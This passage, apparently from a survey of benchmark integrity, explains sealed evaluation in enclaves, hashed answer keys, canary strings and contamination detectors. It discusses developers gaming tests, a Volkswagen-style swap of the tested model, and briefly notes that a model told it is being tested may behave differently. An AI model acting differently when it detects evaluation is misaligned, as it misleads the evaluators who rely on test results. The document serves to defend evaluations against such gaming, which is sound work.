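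The argument for private content draws on economic models in which an evaluator chooses a scoring rule and a developer then responds. If the developer knows the 200 questions on a test, the easiest way to get a high score is to teach the model those answers. If the evaluator instead draws the 200 questions at random from 10,000, a developer who has prepared 200 answers will on average find only 4 of them on the test, so improving the model in general becomes the better way to raise the score. Truong and colleagues cite a proof by Braverman and Garg (2020) that, in a related economic model, an evaluator needs some randomness to get the best balance between accurate decisions and effort wasted on gaming.

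Hiding how much each ability counts can also help. Suppose a developer has ten units of effort to divide between coding and maths, and the evaluator will toss a coin to decide which one counts. Putting everything into coding earns 10 or 0, while an even split guarantees 5. Both average 5, so a developer who dislikes risk will split the effort and improve both abilities. Ederer and colleagues (2018) show that such a scheme can beat the best transparent one if the developer dislikes risk and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does.

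Other results in this literature show drawbacks to secrecy. Ghalme and colleagues (2021) find that hiding a scoring rule can make decisions less accurate, particularly if the evaluator does not know what people think the rule is. Bechavod and colleagues (2022) show that groups can pool what they learn about a hidden rule, and that some groups become better informed than others. Developers could similarly compare their scores to infer what a fixed private test contains. The models in this literature were not built for AI benchmarks, and they provide weaker support for secrecy when developers respond to a known target by improving real ability.

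The proposal is unclear about scoring. Truong and colleagues treat the scoring rule as content and want thresholds kept hidden, but they also say a benchmark should disclose its scoring criteria. They point to Chatbot Arena, whose published rating formula gave companies something to optimize. But hiding the formula would not have stopped companies from testing many versions of a model and publishing one. A holder with a secret formula could also change it to favor a client. It seems better to publish the scoring rule and hide only the questions and answer keys, much as ARC Prize publishes its testing code.

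A public design would not have exposed FrontierMath's errors either, because they were in individual problems and answers. Someone independent has to read some of the items. A small random sample would have been enough to suggest that the error rate was well above Epoch's estimate of 7%. With 42% of the problems faulty, outside experts checking 12 at random could expect to find five faulty ones, compared with fewer than one if Epoch's estimate were right. The chance of drawing no faulty problems would have been about 1 in 700. This check would use up only 12 of the 350 problems, but it would not tell Epoch which of the others to fix, and it would depend on the experts recognising the errors, which is hard when a problem takes a researcher hours or days.

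Truong and colleagues recognise that hidden items still become less useful with use, and recommend that evaluators rotate them, generate new ones or limit how often they use each one. They do not say who should pay for the replacements. Their division of content from design also does not keep the questions out of API calls.

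## Testing without revealing the questions or the model

To test a closed model, usually either the evaluator has to reveal the questions or the developer has to share the model's weights (its trained parameters). Questions sent through an API reach the developer's servers, and running the model anywhere else normally requires a copy of the weights. Developers guard the weights closely because they can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce and because a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

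Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. They define a privacy problem as one side needing information that the other wants to hide, and call it mutual if this happens in both directions. The evaluator needs a working model, while the developer wants to hide the weights. The developer may not need the questions themselves, but it does need assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits, and the easiest way to get that is to watch what the evaluator sends.

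Bucknall and colleagues argue that current practice mostly protects the developer. Evaluators have little power to demand more than a promise such as zero data retention, because most external testing is voluntary.

Secrecy also has a drawback, because a developer often knows best how to test its own model. After one outside audit, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more concerning behavior if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that evaluators could get much of this benefit without revealing their methods if developers told them more about the model.

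### Five ways to run the test

The TRUCE system that Rajore and colleagues built supports five arrangements, which differ in who has to trust whom.

| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Who can read the weights | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs the model behind an API | Evaluator and developer | Developer | The developer trains on the questions |
| The evaluator runs the model | Evaluator | Developer and evaluator | The evaluator leaks the weights or reports false scores |
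| A third party runs the test | Evaluator and third party | Developer and third party | The third party leaks either one |
| An enclave runs the test | Evaluator | Developer | Someone breaks the hardware or the software on it |
| Both sides use multi-party computation | Evaluator | Developer, though the evaluator learns the model's architecture | One side departs from the protocol |

In multi-party computation, two computers work out a result together by exchanging scrambled numbers, without either learning the other's input. It needs no trusted machine, but it is slow. Rajore and colleagues timed Llama2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a test with 5,153 items. An ordinary machine took 0.0530 seconds per item and an enclave 0.0535 seconds, about 1% more. Multi-party computation took 12.3 seconds per item, so the whole test would last almost 18 hours instead of under five minutes.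 Communication probably takes up most of that time, since the two machines would exchange about 199,000 gigabytes.

Using a neutral third party requires no new technology, but Bucknall and colleagues expect developers to resist giving up control. The enclave is therefore the most practical choice for a large closed model.

### How an enclave works

An enclave is a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Its original purpose was to protect cloud customers from their provider. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer and an evaluator can share one.

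The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. The chip uses these numbers to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes a certificate that lets anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave stops.

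Encryption doesn't stop a program inside the enclave from sending the questions out, so the evaluator also needs to know which programs are running. Each layer of software computes a *hash* of the next layer before starting it. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a completely different string. The enclave then issues a signed report of these hashes, called an *attestation*.

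A test then goes as follows:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree to work together, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud provider. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. Each side requests an attestation and includes a random number in the request. The same number has to appear in the report, which proves that the report is not an old copy.
3. Each side compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. The report also contains a key for encrypting data so that only this enclave can read it.
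4. The developer sends its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends its questions and test code, all encrypted.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs it only after both have approved.
6. The enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both sides, as they agreed beforehand.

The hashes in the third step mean little unless someone can rebuild the software from its source code and get the same values. Otherwise the evaluator knows that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not what the program does.

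The code review lets the developer check what the evaluator is doing without seeing the questions. But the code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues address this by letting each side black out parts of its code, while a separate program checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an approved list. A function that adds two tables of numbers can be on the list, for example, because it can't send anything over a network. The evaluator can then approve code that it can't fully read.

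### The August 2026 pilot

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced on 27 August, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that Google DeepMind had let outsiders test one of its closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in this way. They call the model "frontier class", although it is a small, cheap model from Google's 2025 range.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, ran tests using unreleased prompts from MLCommons, the consortium behind the AILuminate safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran tests using its own private prompts, designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined, another nonprofit, supplied PySyft, the open-source software that coordinated the exchange. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators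 could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses.

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* lists 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones for the official test in each language. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had processed. They covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. A misuse filter on an ordinary API would tend to flag and keep such text. If the enclave worked as intended, these prompts are still unseen, and AVERI can use them again on Google's next model.

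The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with an Intel processor and one Nvidia H100, an AI chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google sent the weights into the enclave. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and had its own staff grade them.

The pilot's technical report, by Trask and colleagues, does not give the number of prompts, the model's scores or the cost of the run, so outsiders can't tell whether this was a full safety test or a short demonstration. The report puts the extra computing time at under 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the pilot. Trask and colleagues regard legal agreements and code review as the main burden.

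In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute tested GPT-2, a small model that anyone can download, on questions from a public biology dataset. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only code that both sides approved, and that the evaluation took under two hours. Trask and colleagues report that the sample was only five rows of data. Bucknall and colleagues point out that the trial also revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator. This would be a serious drawback with a commercial model.

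The largest models will be harder to test this way. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model alone take up 1,000 gigabytes, which requires at least 13 H100s. The enclave would then have to extend across many chips with encrypted connections between them, which Trask and colleagues name as their next goal.

### How much AVERI still had to trust Google

In theory, an enclave leaks only if the cloud provider and the chip's manufacturer work together against the user. That was less reassuring in this pilot, because the cloud provider was Google, the company the evaluators wanted to hide their prompts from.

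The pilot also fell short of the full design. Google's software for running Gemini uses proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering work to replace, so some of the code could neither be inspected nor checked against the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get identical hashes, because the build process uses private signing keys. Finally, Google's own services sign and verify the attestation.

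A dishonest Google could therefore, in principle, have hidden a function that copied the prompts, or have vouched for an altered enclave. Trask and colleagues disclose all these gaps, but their phrase "cryptographic guarantees" is too strong for what AVERI received. Everyone on the paper belongs to an organisation that took part, and its first author is affiliated with both Google and OpenMined, so an independent security review would be valuable.

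The pilot still protected much better than an API call against accidents, such as a prompt that stays in a log and later ends up in a training set. It also made deliberate cheating harder, since someone would have had to tamper with a system that outsiders were checking. Running the enclave on another company's cloud would reduce the evaluator's dependence on Google, but Google would have to put its weights on a competitor's machines.

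An evaluator who moved to another cloud would still rely on the hardware. If a chip's secret numbers leaked, whoever had them could sign a false attestation for an ordinary computer. An evaluator could then check the signature correctly and still send the questions to a machine where anyone could read them. A flaw in any layer of the enclave's software could also expose the questions. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, recommend combining enclaves with legal agreements and physical safeguards. They would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, but don't consider this feasible for now.

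### Publishing hashed answers

Hashing can also protect an answer key without special hardware. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed this for tests of dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, where a published key would itself be harmful. A *hashmark* is a test with readable questions and hashed answers. Nobody can calculate an answer directly from its hash, but a developer can hash its model's answer to each question and check whether it matches the published hash.

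Several experts write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor passes the questions, without the hashes, to the other experts, who answer the ones they can and hash those answers too. The auditor drops any question that too few experts answered or for which their hashes don't match. This checks the answer key independently without revealing it to the auditor.

Hashed answers are vulnerable to guessing, since anyone can hash "yes" and "no" and see which one matches. Multiple-choice answers are almost as easy to find. Bricman therefore recommends obscure answers and a deliberately slow hashing method that takes about a minute per guess on one processor core. If the answer is one of 10,000 chemical names, trying them all takes about a week on one core but only ten minutes on 1,000 cores. A language model can shorten the search by suggesting the most likely names first. If the right name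 is among its top 100 guesses, a single core finds it in under two hours.

Each hash combines the answer with its question, so attackers can't prepare one table of hashes for the whole test. But the format suits only questions with one exact answer, because a different spelling gives a different hash. Developers also grade themselves, so they could lie about the result.

Hashmarks are therefore a poor way to keep items unseen. The questions are public, so a developer can pay experts to answer them and train a model on their answers. Bricman's method makes it harder to learn dangerous facts from a test, which is a different aim from keeping the items unseen.

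### Hashing a whole test in advance

An evaluator can also use a hash to prove that it didn't change a test after seeing the scores. It puts the questions, answer key and grading code in one file, adds a long random string and publishes the file's hash before the first model takes the test. If it uses SHA-256, a standard hashing method, the hash is 64 characters long and reveals nothing about the questions. When the evaluator retires the test and publishes the file, anyone can compute the hash again. If the evaluator has altered even one answer, the hashes won't match.

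The random string stops someone who already has the questions and the grading code from finding the answer key by trying every possibility. A test with 20 yes-or-no questions has only about a million possible answer keys, which an ordinary computer can hash in seconds.

If the evaluator hashes each item separately, with its own random string, an auditor can check some items while the test is still in use. The auditor picks a few at random from the published list of hashes, and the evaluator shows the auditor only those items. The evaluator can't replace a faulty item with a sound one, because the replacement wouldn't match the hash.

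A matching hash proves only that the file existed in that form when the evaluator published the hash. An evaluator could publish hashes of ten tests and later reveal only the test with the most convenient result, so it should announce in advance which hash belongs to which test. It could also run a different file from the one it hashed. An enclave can rule that out by hashing the test file it receives and including the hash with the score.

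### Is the tested model the one people use?

A developer could put one version of a model in the enclave and sell another. Bucknall and colleagues see a motive for this, since the version that does best in a safety test may not be the most useful to customers. They compare such a swap with the Volkswagen case, in which cars recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran their emission controls differently on the road. An AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it would not need software to recognise one.

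Checking that the tested version matches the released one is "a nontrivial problem" (LessWrong post, *toward a better evaluations ecosystem*). Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an ID that identifies it without describing it. A hash of the weights could serve as that ID. The enclave can compute the hash during the test, but customers can compare it with the released model only if that model also runs in an enclave. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes such a service from Microsoft, which publishes the approved versions of the model, its supporting software and its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request). The system prompt matters because the same weights can behave differently under different instructions.

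If the released model runs on ordinary servers, an evaluator can still roughly compare it with the tested version by sending both the same public practice prompts. With 1,000 prompts and a pass rate of 90%, a gap of about 2.6 points would be statistically significant. This would catch a mix-up or a very different model, but a developer who wanted to cheat could recognise the public prompts and answer them with the tested version.

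### Errors, repeated scores and web access

Faulty items are even harder to find in a sealed test than in an ordinary private one. In the Gemini pilot, Google saw neither the prompts nor the responses, so it could not notice a badly worded prompt or dispute a grade. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators who meet a quality standard. Accreditation might improve evaluators' work in general, but it would not by itself reveal a wrong answer key.

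An enclave also doesn't stop scores from revealing information about the test, so a developer who can repeat a sealed test can still overfit to it. But each run needs the evaluator's approval, so the evaluator can limit the number of attempts and publish how many versions the developer tried.

Tests that need the live web don't work with this design, because an enclave keeps its contents secret partly by blocking outgoing messages, including search queries. To test online research, the evaluator would have to load stored web pages into the enclave beforehand.

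## Canary strings, watermarks and other leak detectors

Sealed execution cannot protect a test that is already public or has passed through a company's API. The evaluator can still help careful developers keep such a test out of their training data, and can check afterwards whether they did.

The usual tool is a *canary string*, a unique random string that the test's makers put in its files. Before training, a developer can search the training data for the string and drop every file that contains it. After training, an auditor can check whether the model can reproduce the string, which it would be very unlikely to produce by chance.

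Researchers first used canaries to audit language models for memorisation. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) planted random sequences in training text and found that models memorised them early in training, even when the sequences were very rare. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks from 2022, used the idea to protect a test. Each of its tasks contains a canary in the form of a GUID, a standard identifier with 32 hexadecimal digits, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). Many other benchmarks included the same string, as the forum post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* explains, so a developer who filters on it also removes tests they don't know about.

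### Testing whether a model knows the string

The simplest check is to ask the model for the string. A model that writes out all 32 digits correctly must have seen them somewhere, and the check works through any API because it needs only text. But a model may have learned the string too weakly to recite it, in which case the auditor has to compare probabilities.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole string. The auditor computes this for the true canary and for 999 decoys, which are random strings of the same form, then ranks all 1,000 from most to least probable. If the model never saw the canary, it is equally likely to take any rank. It would then come first by chance once in 1,000 times, so first place gives a p-value of 0.001. In general, the p-value is the rank divided by 1,000, so 50th place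 is the lowest that reaches the conventional 5% level.

Researchers often convert the rank into *exposure* in a narrower sense than elsewhere in this field:

log₂(number of strings) − log₂(rank).

First place among 1,000 candidates gives about 10 bits, and 500th place gives 1 bit. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) ranks a planted code among 20,000 candidates, so the maximum is about 14.3 bits. It gives ties the worse rank, so a model that assigns every string the same probability doesn't appear to have memorised one. The result is only a rank among the chosen candidates and does not measure how likely the model is to produce the code.

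The decoys must look like the true string, or the model may rank the true one higher only because its format is more familiar. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) planted false network identifiers in a model's fine-tuning data and compared each with 100 variants that shared its address range, suffix or manufacturer code. An auditor who tests several canaries must also allow for luck. If there are ten, even a clean model has about a 1% chance of ranking at least one of them first among 1,000.

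This version of the test needs either a copy of the model or an API that returns probabilities for text the auditor supplies. Most commercial APIs offer neither, so public evidence on the leading models comes from what those models recite.

### Do developers filter on canaries?

Several leading models can reproduce the BIG-bench canary string. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) relays tests in which GPT-4-base and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so. GPT-4-base also recalled large portions of the code for four of the 19 BIG-bench tasks tested, so its training data included task files and not just discussions of the string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 as able to reproduce the string too.

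Google chooses not to filter on canaries and instead searches for the text of benchmark questions. In a reply to the post, a commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argues that this method is stronger because it also finds forum discussions and model transcripts that quote a question without the canary, though the commenter would personally use both.

Using both text search and canaries seems right, because each finds files that the other misses. A text search works only for tests that Google knows about and has a copy of. A canary can protect an obscure test, or one released the week before, even if the developer has never read its questions. Filtering on a fixed string also takes little compute, and the main loss is a few harmless pages that quote the string.

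Anthropic does filter on canaries, according to its November 2025 system card (the report a developer publishes with a model) for Claude Opus 4.5. It used three methods:

- It removed documents that contained five or more exact question-answer pairs from a test.
- For longer tests, it split all text into overlapping runs of 20 tokens (words or parts of words) and dropped documents that shared more than 40% of these runs with a test.
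- It dropped documents, or collections of related documents, that contained the BIG-bench canary or a similar one from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

Yet Opus 4.5 is one of the models reported to reproduce the BIG-bench string. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how the string got past the company's filters. An exact search would miss a copy with a line break in the middle, and Anthropic acknowledges that its filters missed other test documents because of differences in formatting. A model's ability to reproduce the string therefore doesn't prove that its developer ignored it.

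Anthropic's later system cards make its practice harder to follow. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, still has a section on decontamination. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, has no such section. Its paragraph on training data mentions "deduplication and classification" as examples of the company's filtering methods. Anthropic may well still filter on canaries, but that description isn't enough for a test's maker to rely on it.

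OpenAI called for "strict adherence to canary strings" in its February 2026 announcement about SWE-bench Verified and advised test makers to password-protect their files. A password protects against crawlers better than a canary does because it stops them from reading the file.

### Copies without the string

A canary string protects only the file that contains it. If someone pastes a single question into a forum, or translates or paraphrases it, the new copy lacks the string. The semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data would pass any canary filter. A test may also keep its string in a description file and its questions in other files. A filter that drops only the description then leaves the questions in place, which is a good reason to remove related documents together, as Anthropic does.

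Some copies keep the canary string. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) measured whether visible canaries survive the software that turns web pages into input for AI agents. The paper shows the best eight of 30 canaries. Ordinary cleaning tools kept almost all of the eight, and each survived more than 60% of the time when a language model extracted the text. A typical canary in a training set may do worse, both because these were the best eight and because training data goes through different software. A string in the middle of a question is also harder to lose than one in a page footer.

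API calls usually omit the canary too, because the evaluator sends the question without the rest of the file. Adding the string to the prompt would let the company filter its logs, but it would also show the model that it is being tested, which could change its behavior.

Anthropic found leftovers of this kind in Opus 4.5's training data. On one problem from AIME, a school mathematics competition, the model calculated 27,903 + 32,768 = 60,671 and then answered 237, which is correct but doesn't follow from its working. The likely cause, according to Anthropic, was that reworded AIME questions, official solutions and answers written by other models had passed through its filters. The company asks people to attach canaries to published model responses as well as to tests.

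A developer who wants to cheat can delete the canary string and keep the questions. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026) discusses the same weakness in audits of models trained on DNA sequences, where someone can strip out conspicuous canaries before training so that the audit finds nothing. Filtering still needs a conspicuous string, so a test's makers can put a well-known one at the top of each file and, for auditing, hide an invented detail inside the items, such as an unusual account number. An auditor can later rank that number against other account numbers of the same length.

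### Exposure without inflation

As with recited tasks, a reproduced canary string doesn't show how much the leak raised the score. A model may reproduce the string because its training data included a blog post about canaries, or it may have been trained on the whole test without scoring any higher. CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts, seems to be an example of the second case. *Benchmark Contamination*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic found most of CharXiv's question-answer pairs in the model's training data. Anthropic then altered 100 items, trying to keep their difficulty the same. Mythos Preview and two competitors' models all scored slightly higher on the altered items. This suggests that the leak didn't inflate the score much, though 100 items are too few to rule out a small effect, and the altered items may have been slightly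 easier. Anthropic couldn't make comparable variants of MMMU-Pro, a test with many leaked images, and left its score out.

Testing a model without its tools can help estimate the most that memorised answers could be inflating its score. BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure facts on the web, so a model without web access should rarely succeed. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on it with no tools and no reasoning phase before its answers, and the model still got 24.0% right. It reached some of those answers by reasoning at length from general knowledge, and counting only short transcripts left 15.1%, which Anthropic treats as a rough upper bound on memorised answers.

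That bound implies a much smaller inflation than 15 points, because the model would have found most of the memorised answers on the web anyway. With tools it scored 86.9%. If it had memorised 15.1% of the answers and got all of those right, it must have solved about 84.6% of the rest. By the earlier formula, the leak then added 0.151 × (100 − 84.6), or 2.3 points, provided the memorised questions were as hard as the others.

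### Order tests

The order of a benchmark's items may reveal a leak even if the benchmark has no canary. If its makers shuffled the questions before publishing them, a model should not find the published order more likely than any other unless it trained on the file and learned which question follows which. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a test with a known false-alarm rate.

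In the simple version, the auditor joins all the items into one long text, computes its probability in the published order, and does the same for *m* random orders. The p-value is

(number of random orders that beat the published one + 1) / (*m* + 1).

With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1%. A much smaller p-value would take an impractical number of shuffles, so Oren and colleagues split the test set into 50 blocks. Within each block, they compared the log probability of the published order with the average for 51 shuffled orders. They then used a t-test to check whether the published order had a higher log probability on average across the blocks. A small but consistent difference can produce a low p-value this way, even if the published order isn't more probable than nearly all the shuffled ones.

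To check the method, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten test sets, most of which had about 1,000 items. Each set appeared between 1 and 100 times. The method detected every set that appeared at least ten times, and sometimes one that appeared only twice. For one set, the p-value was 2 in 100 billion. On four public language models, the method found little evidence of widespread contamination.

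The method requires access to the model's probabilities. It also assumes that the published order is random, so a test that runs from easy to hard, or groups questions by subject, could raise a false alarm. It detects accidental leaks better than deliberate training, because a developer who shuffles the questions before fine-tuning a model on them leaves no order to detect. It also wouldn't detect a leak from a forum page that quotes a single item.

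### Membership inference

*Membership inference* means working out from a model's behavior whether a particular text was in its training data. It can be used on single passages that carry no canary. Most methods rely on the model's probabilities, but SimMIA, from *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026), needs only the text a model generates.

For each word in a passage, SimMIA gives the model the preceding text, samples the next word several times, and measures how close the samples are in meaning to the true word. It then repeats this with unrelated, unseen text in front of the passage. The added text disturbs the model's predictions more when the model has trained on the passage, and SimMIA's final score reflects the size of that disturbance.

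On 32-word Wikipedia passages, SimMIA ranked a trained-on passage above an unseen one 87% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 76% for GPT-5-Chat, compared with 50% for guessing. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unseen passages, it caught 51%, 29% and 21% of the trained-on ones, respectively. Results improve when the API provides the model's probabilities, which raised the ranking figure for GPT-4.1-mini from 85% to 94%.

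These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The passages in the training data described events from 2015 and 2016, while the unseen ones described events from 2025. A model can predict text about well-known older events more easily even if it was never trained on that exact passage. On a different benchmark with open models, SimMIA scored only 52% to 57% for ordinary web pages, where a leaked test is most likely to appear.

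A signal that is weak for any single item can still reveal that a whole test has leaked. If SimMIA caught 21% of trained-on items and wrongly flagged 5% of others, a fully leaked 200-item test would produce about 42 flags and a clean one about 10. A clean test would almost never produce 42 flags by chance. But the auditor has to measure the 5% rate on unseen items that are just as easy to predict, and so still needs something like a twin test.

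Membership inference can also leak the test items it is used to check. Sampling every word of an item sends nearly all of its text to the model's provider many times. The method suits tests that are already public. For private items, an auditor should use it only with a copy of the model that runs on the auditor's own machines or in an enclave.

### Watermarked rewordings

A *watermark* is a statistical pattern that a language model leaves in text. Before publication, the evaluator has a model reword the questions. A secret key divides the vocabulary into favored and unfavored words, with a new division after each word, and the model chooses favored words slightly more often. Readers don't notice the pattern, but a model trained on the text may pick up the same bias, which an auditor with the key can measure.

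Suppose half the vocabulary is favored at each step. A model that never trained on the test should then predict favored words about 50% of the time on the published text. Over 10,000 independent predictions, the standard error is 0.5 points, so a share of 51% would be weak evidence of training and 52% would be strong evidence. In practice, the auditor counts repeated phrases only once and prevents the model from copying the watermarked text. Otherwise, a model could lean toward favored words without having trained on the test.

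The evaluator can also detect leaks without a hidden pattern by writing ten equally natural wordings of each question, publishing one at random and keeping the other nine secret. A model that hasn't trained on the questions should assign the published wording the highest probability for about 20 questions out of 200, give or take 4. If a model does so for 40, chance is not a plausible explanation. This works like comparing a canary with its decoys, except that the question itself is the canary, so nobody can remove it without losing the question.

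Both approaches work best with access to the model's probabilities, although an auditor can estimate next-word choices by sampling. The signal weakens if a third party paraphrases the questions again. Rewording can also change a question's difficulty or introduce a mistake, so somebody has to check the new versions. Like a canary, a preference for the published wording is evidence only that the model was exposed to the questions.

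### A ceiling on honest scores

*CapBencher*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses the answer key to detect leaks. Each question has several equally correct answers, and the evaluator picks one at random for the published key. Anyone can grade a model with that key, which a sealed test doesn't allow, but even a perfect model can match the evaluator's picks only by chance unless it has seen the key.

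For example, a question might ask for 17 + 25 and then tell the model to add either 1 or 2. Both 43 and 44 are correct, and a coin toss decides which goes in the key. A model that solves every item will match the key about half the time, however it chooses, because the coin toss is independent of its choice.

On 100 such items, a perfect model's score has a standard deviation of 5 points. The model has about a 4% chance of scoring at least 59% and a 0.2% chance of scoring at least 65%. If it has memorised the key for 20 items, it gets those right and about half of the other 80, for an expected score of 60%. An alarm set at 59% would catch this leak about 63% of the time. With 500 items and the same share leaked, an alarm with the same 4% false-alarm rate would almost never miss the leak.

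A leak can go undetected in a weaker model because the model's score may stay below the 50% ceiling. A model that solves 60% of unseen problems should score 30% on this test. If it memorised the key for 20 of the 100 items, it would score 20 + 24, or 44%, which is 14 points higher but still below the ceiling. It would have to memorise about 29% of the key before its expected score reached 50%. A developer who understands the design could also deliberately keep a model at the ceiling by training it on both correct answers.

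Scores above the ceiling can come from repeated testing as well as from training on the key. If a developer tests 100 versions of a perfect model on 100 items, and each version guesses independently, the best will score about 62.5% by luck. This is still overfitting, which *CapBencher* is designed to detect, but it doesn't prove that anyone trained on the answers.

Capping makes the test less precise. Models that truly solve 80% and 90% of problems score 40% and 45% on the capped test. The gap is half as large and the scores vary more by chance, so telling the models apart takes nearly eight times as many items. *CapBencher* reports that the capped test keeps models in the same order, which is true of their expected scores but not of every small sample. The evaluator knows all the correct answers, so it can avoid this loss of precision in its own analysis by accepting any of them, but outsiders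 who have only the published key can't.

*CapBencher* reports accurate detection across various benchmarks, models and training methods. Its method needs no access to a model's internals, so it is the easiest of these methods to use on a commercial model, but it suits only questions for which the evaluator can provide several defensible answers.

| Method | Preparation before release | Needs model probabilities? | What an alarm means |
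|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting a canary | Put the string in every file | No | The model saw the string, perhaps outside the test |
| Ranking a canary against decoys | Put the string in every file | Yes | The same, with a known false-alarm rate |
| Order test | Shuffle the items | Yes | The model saw many items in the published order |
| SimMIA | Set aside comparable unseen text | No, but they help | The model probably trained on the passage |
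| Watermarked rewordings | Reword with a secret key, or keep spare wordings | Usually | The model trained on the published wording |
| CapBencher | Write several correct answers and pick one at random | No | The developer trained on the key or tuned to it |

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer trained on its test. The evaluator uses a detector that catches 60% of such cases and has a 1% false-alarm rate. If the alarm goes off, the probability rises to 96%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to 15%. An alarm is therefore enough reason to stop relying on the test for that model, but the evaluator should be only a little more confident in the test if there is no alarm.

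The evaluator learns this after the model exists, and perhaps after buyers have seen its score, and still needs fresh items to estimate the true score. In practice, a detector is useful for showing which old tests to compare with fresh items first. Most of the preparation takes little work, but it has to happen before release, since nobody can add a canary, shuffle the order or hold back spare wordings once copies are in circulation.

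## Generating new items for each test

An evaluator who no longer trusts an old test needs new questions. A program can produce them by varying existing ones. The evaluator can also take questions from material that appeared after the model finished training, or ask questions whose answers nobody has published yet.

### Templates

A template is a question with blanks, such as "*Name* buys *x* boxes of *y* pencils and gives away *z*. How many are left?" A program fills in the blanks to make a new item and calculates the answer, *xy* − *z*. With 20 names and 50 possible values for each number, this template gives 2.5 million questions. Truong and colleagues consider templates especially useful for testing commercial models, because a logged question does little harm if it is never used again.

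In 2024 researchers at Apple built GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each. Models' scores varied between versions and tended to fall when only the numbers changed. Other generators also change the structure of a problem. DyVal builds each problem from a random graph of reasoning steps, so an evaluator can make it harder by adding steps. DARG extracts such a graph from an existing question and alters it.

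Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025) write in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?* that templates can give "an infinite number of test samples", but only for certain tasks. A program has to be able to calculate the right answer to each new item, which is possible for an arithmetic problem about how many pencils are left but not for the translation of a new sentence.

Even in maths, 2.5 million versions of the pencil problem give little more information about a model's ability than one version does. Suppose a test has 100 templates, and a model solves every version of 70 of them and no version of the other 30, so it scores 70%. As an estimate of how it would do on other problems of this kind, that score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or 4.6 points, whether the program generates a hundred questions or a million. To make the estimate more precise, someone has to write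 more templates.

A model can also learn the template. A developer who has seen a few versions of the pencil problem can write a program that produces thousands more for training, with answers. The model's score on the next test will then be inflated even if it has seen none of the questions. When Spiesberger and colleagues leaked some MuSR items to models, scores also rose on unleaked MuSR items. A generator had produced the stories in both sets. If a generator's code leaks, a developer can also produce the answers to future tests. The evaluator therefore has to protect the templates and the code as well as the finished questions.

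### Questions newer than the model

LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each one was published, so evaluators can test a model only on problems published after its training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent maths competitions, research papers and news articles. MathArena tests models on maths competitions soon after they take place.

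A model's score can depend heavily on when the test problems were published. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved all ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website, but none of ten recent ones. If GPT-4 had been equally good at both groups, the chance of all ten successes falling among the older problems would have been about 1 in 185,000. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation, though the recent problems may have been harder.

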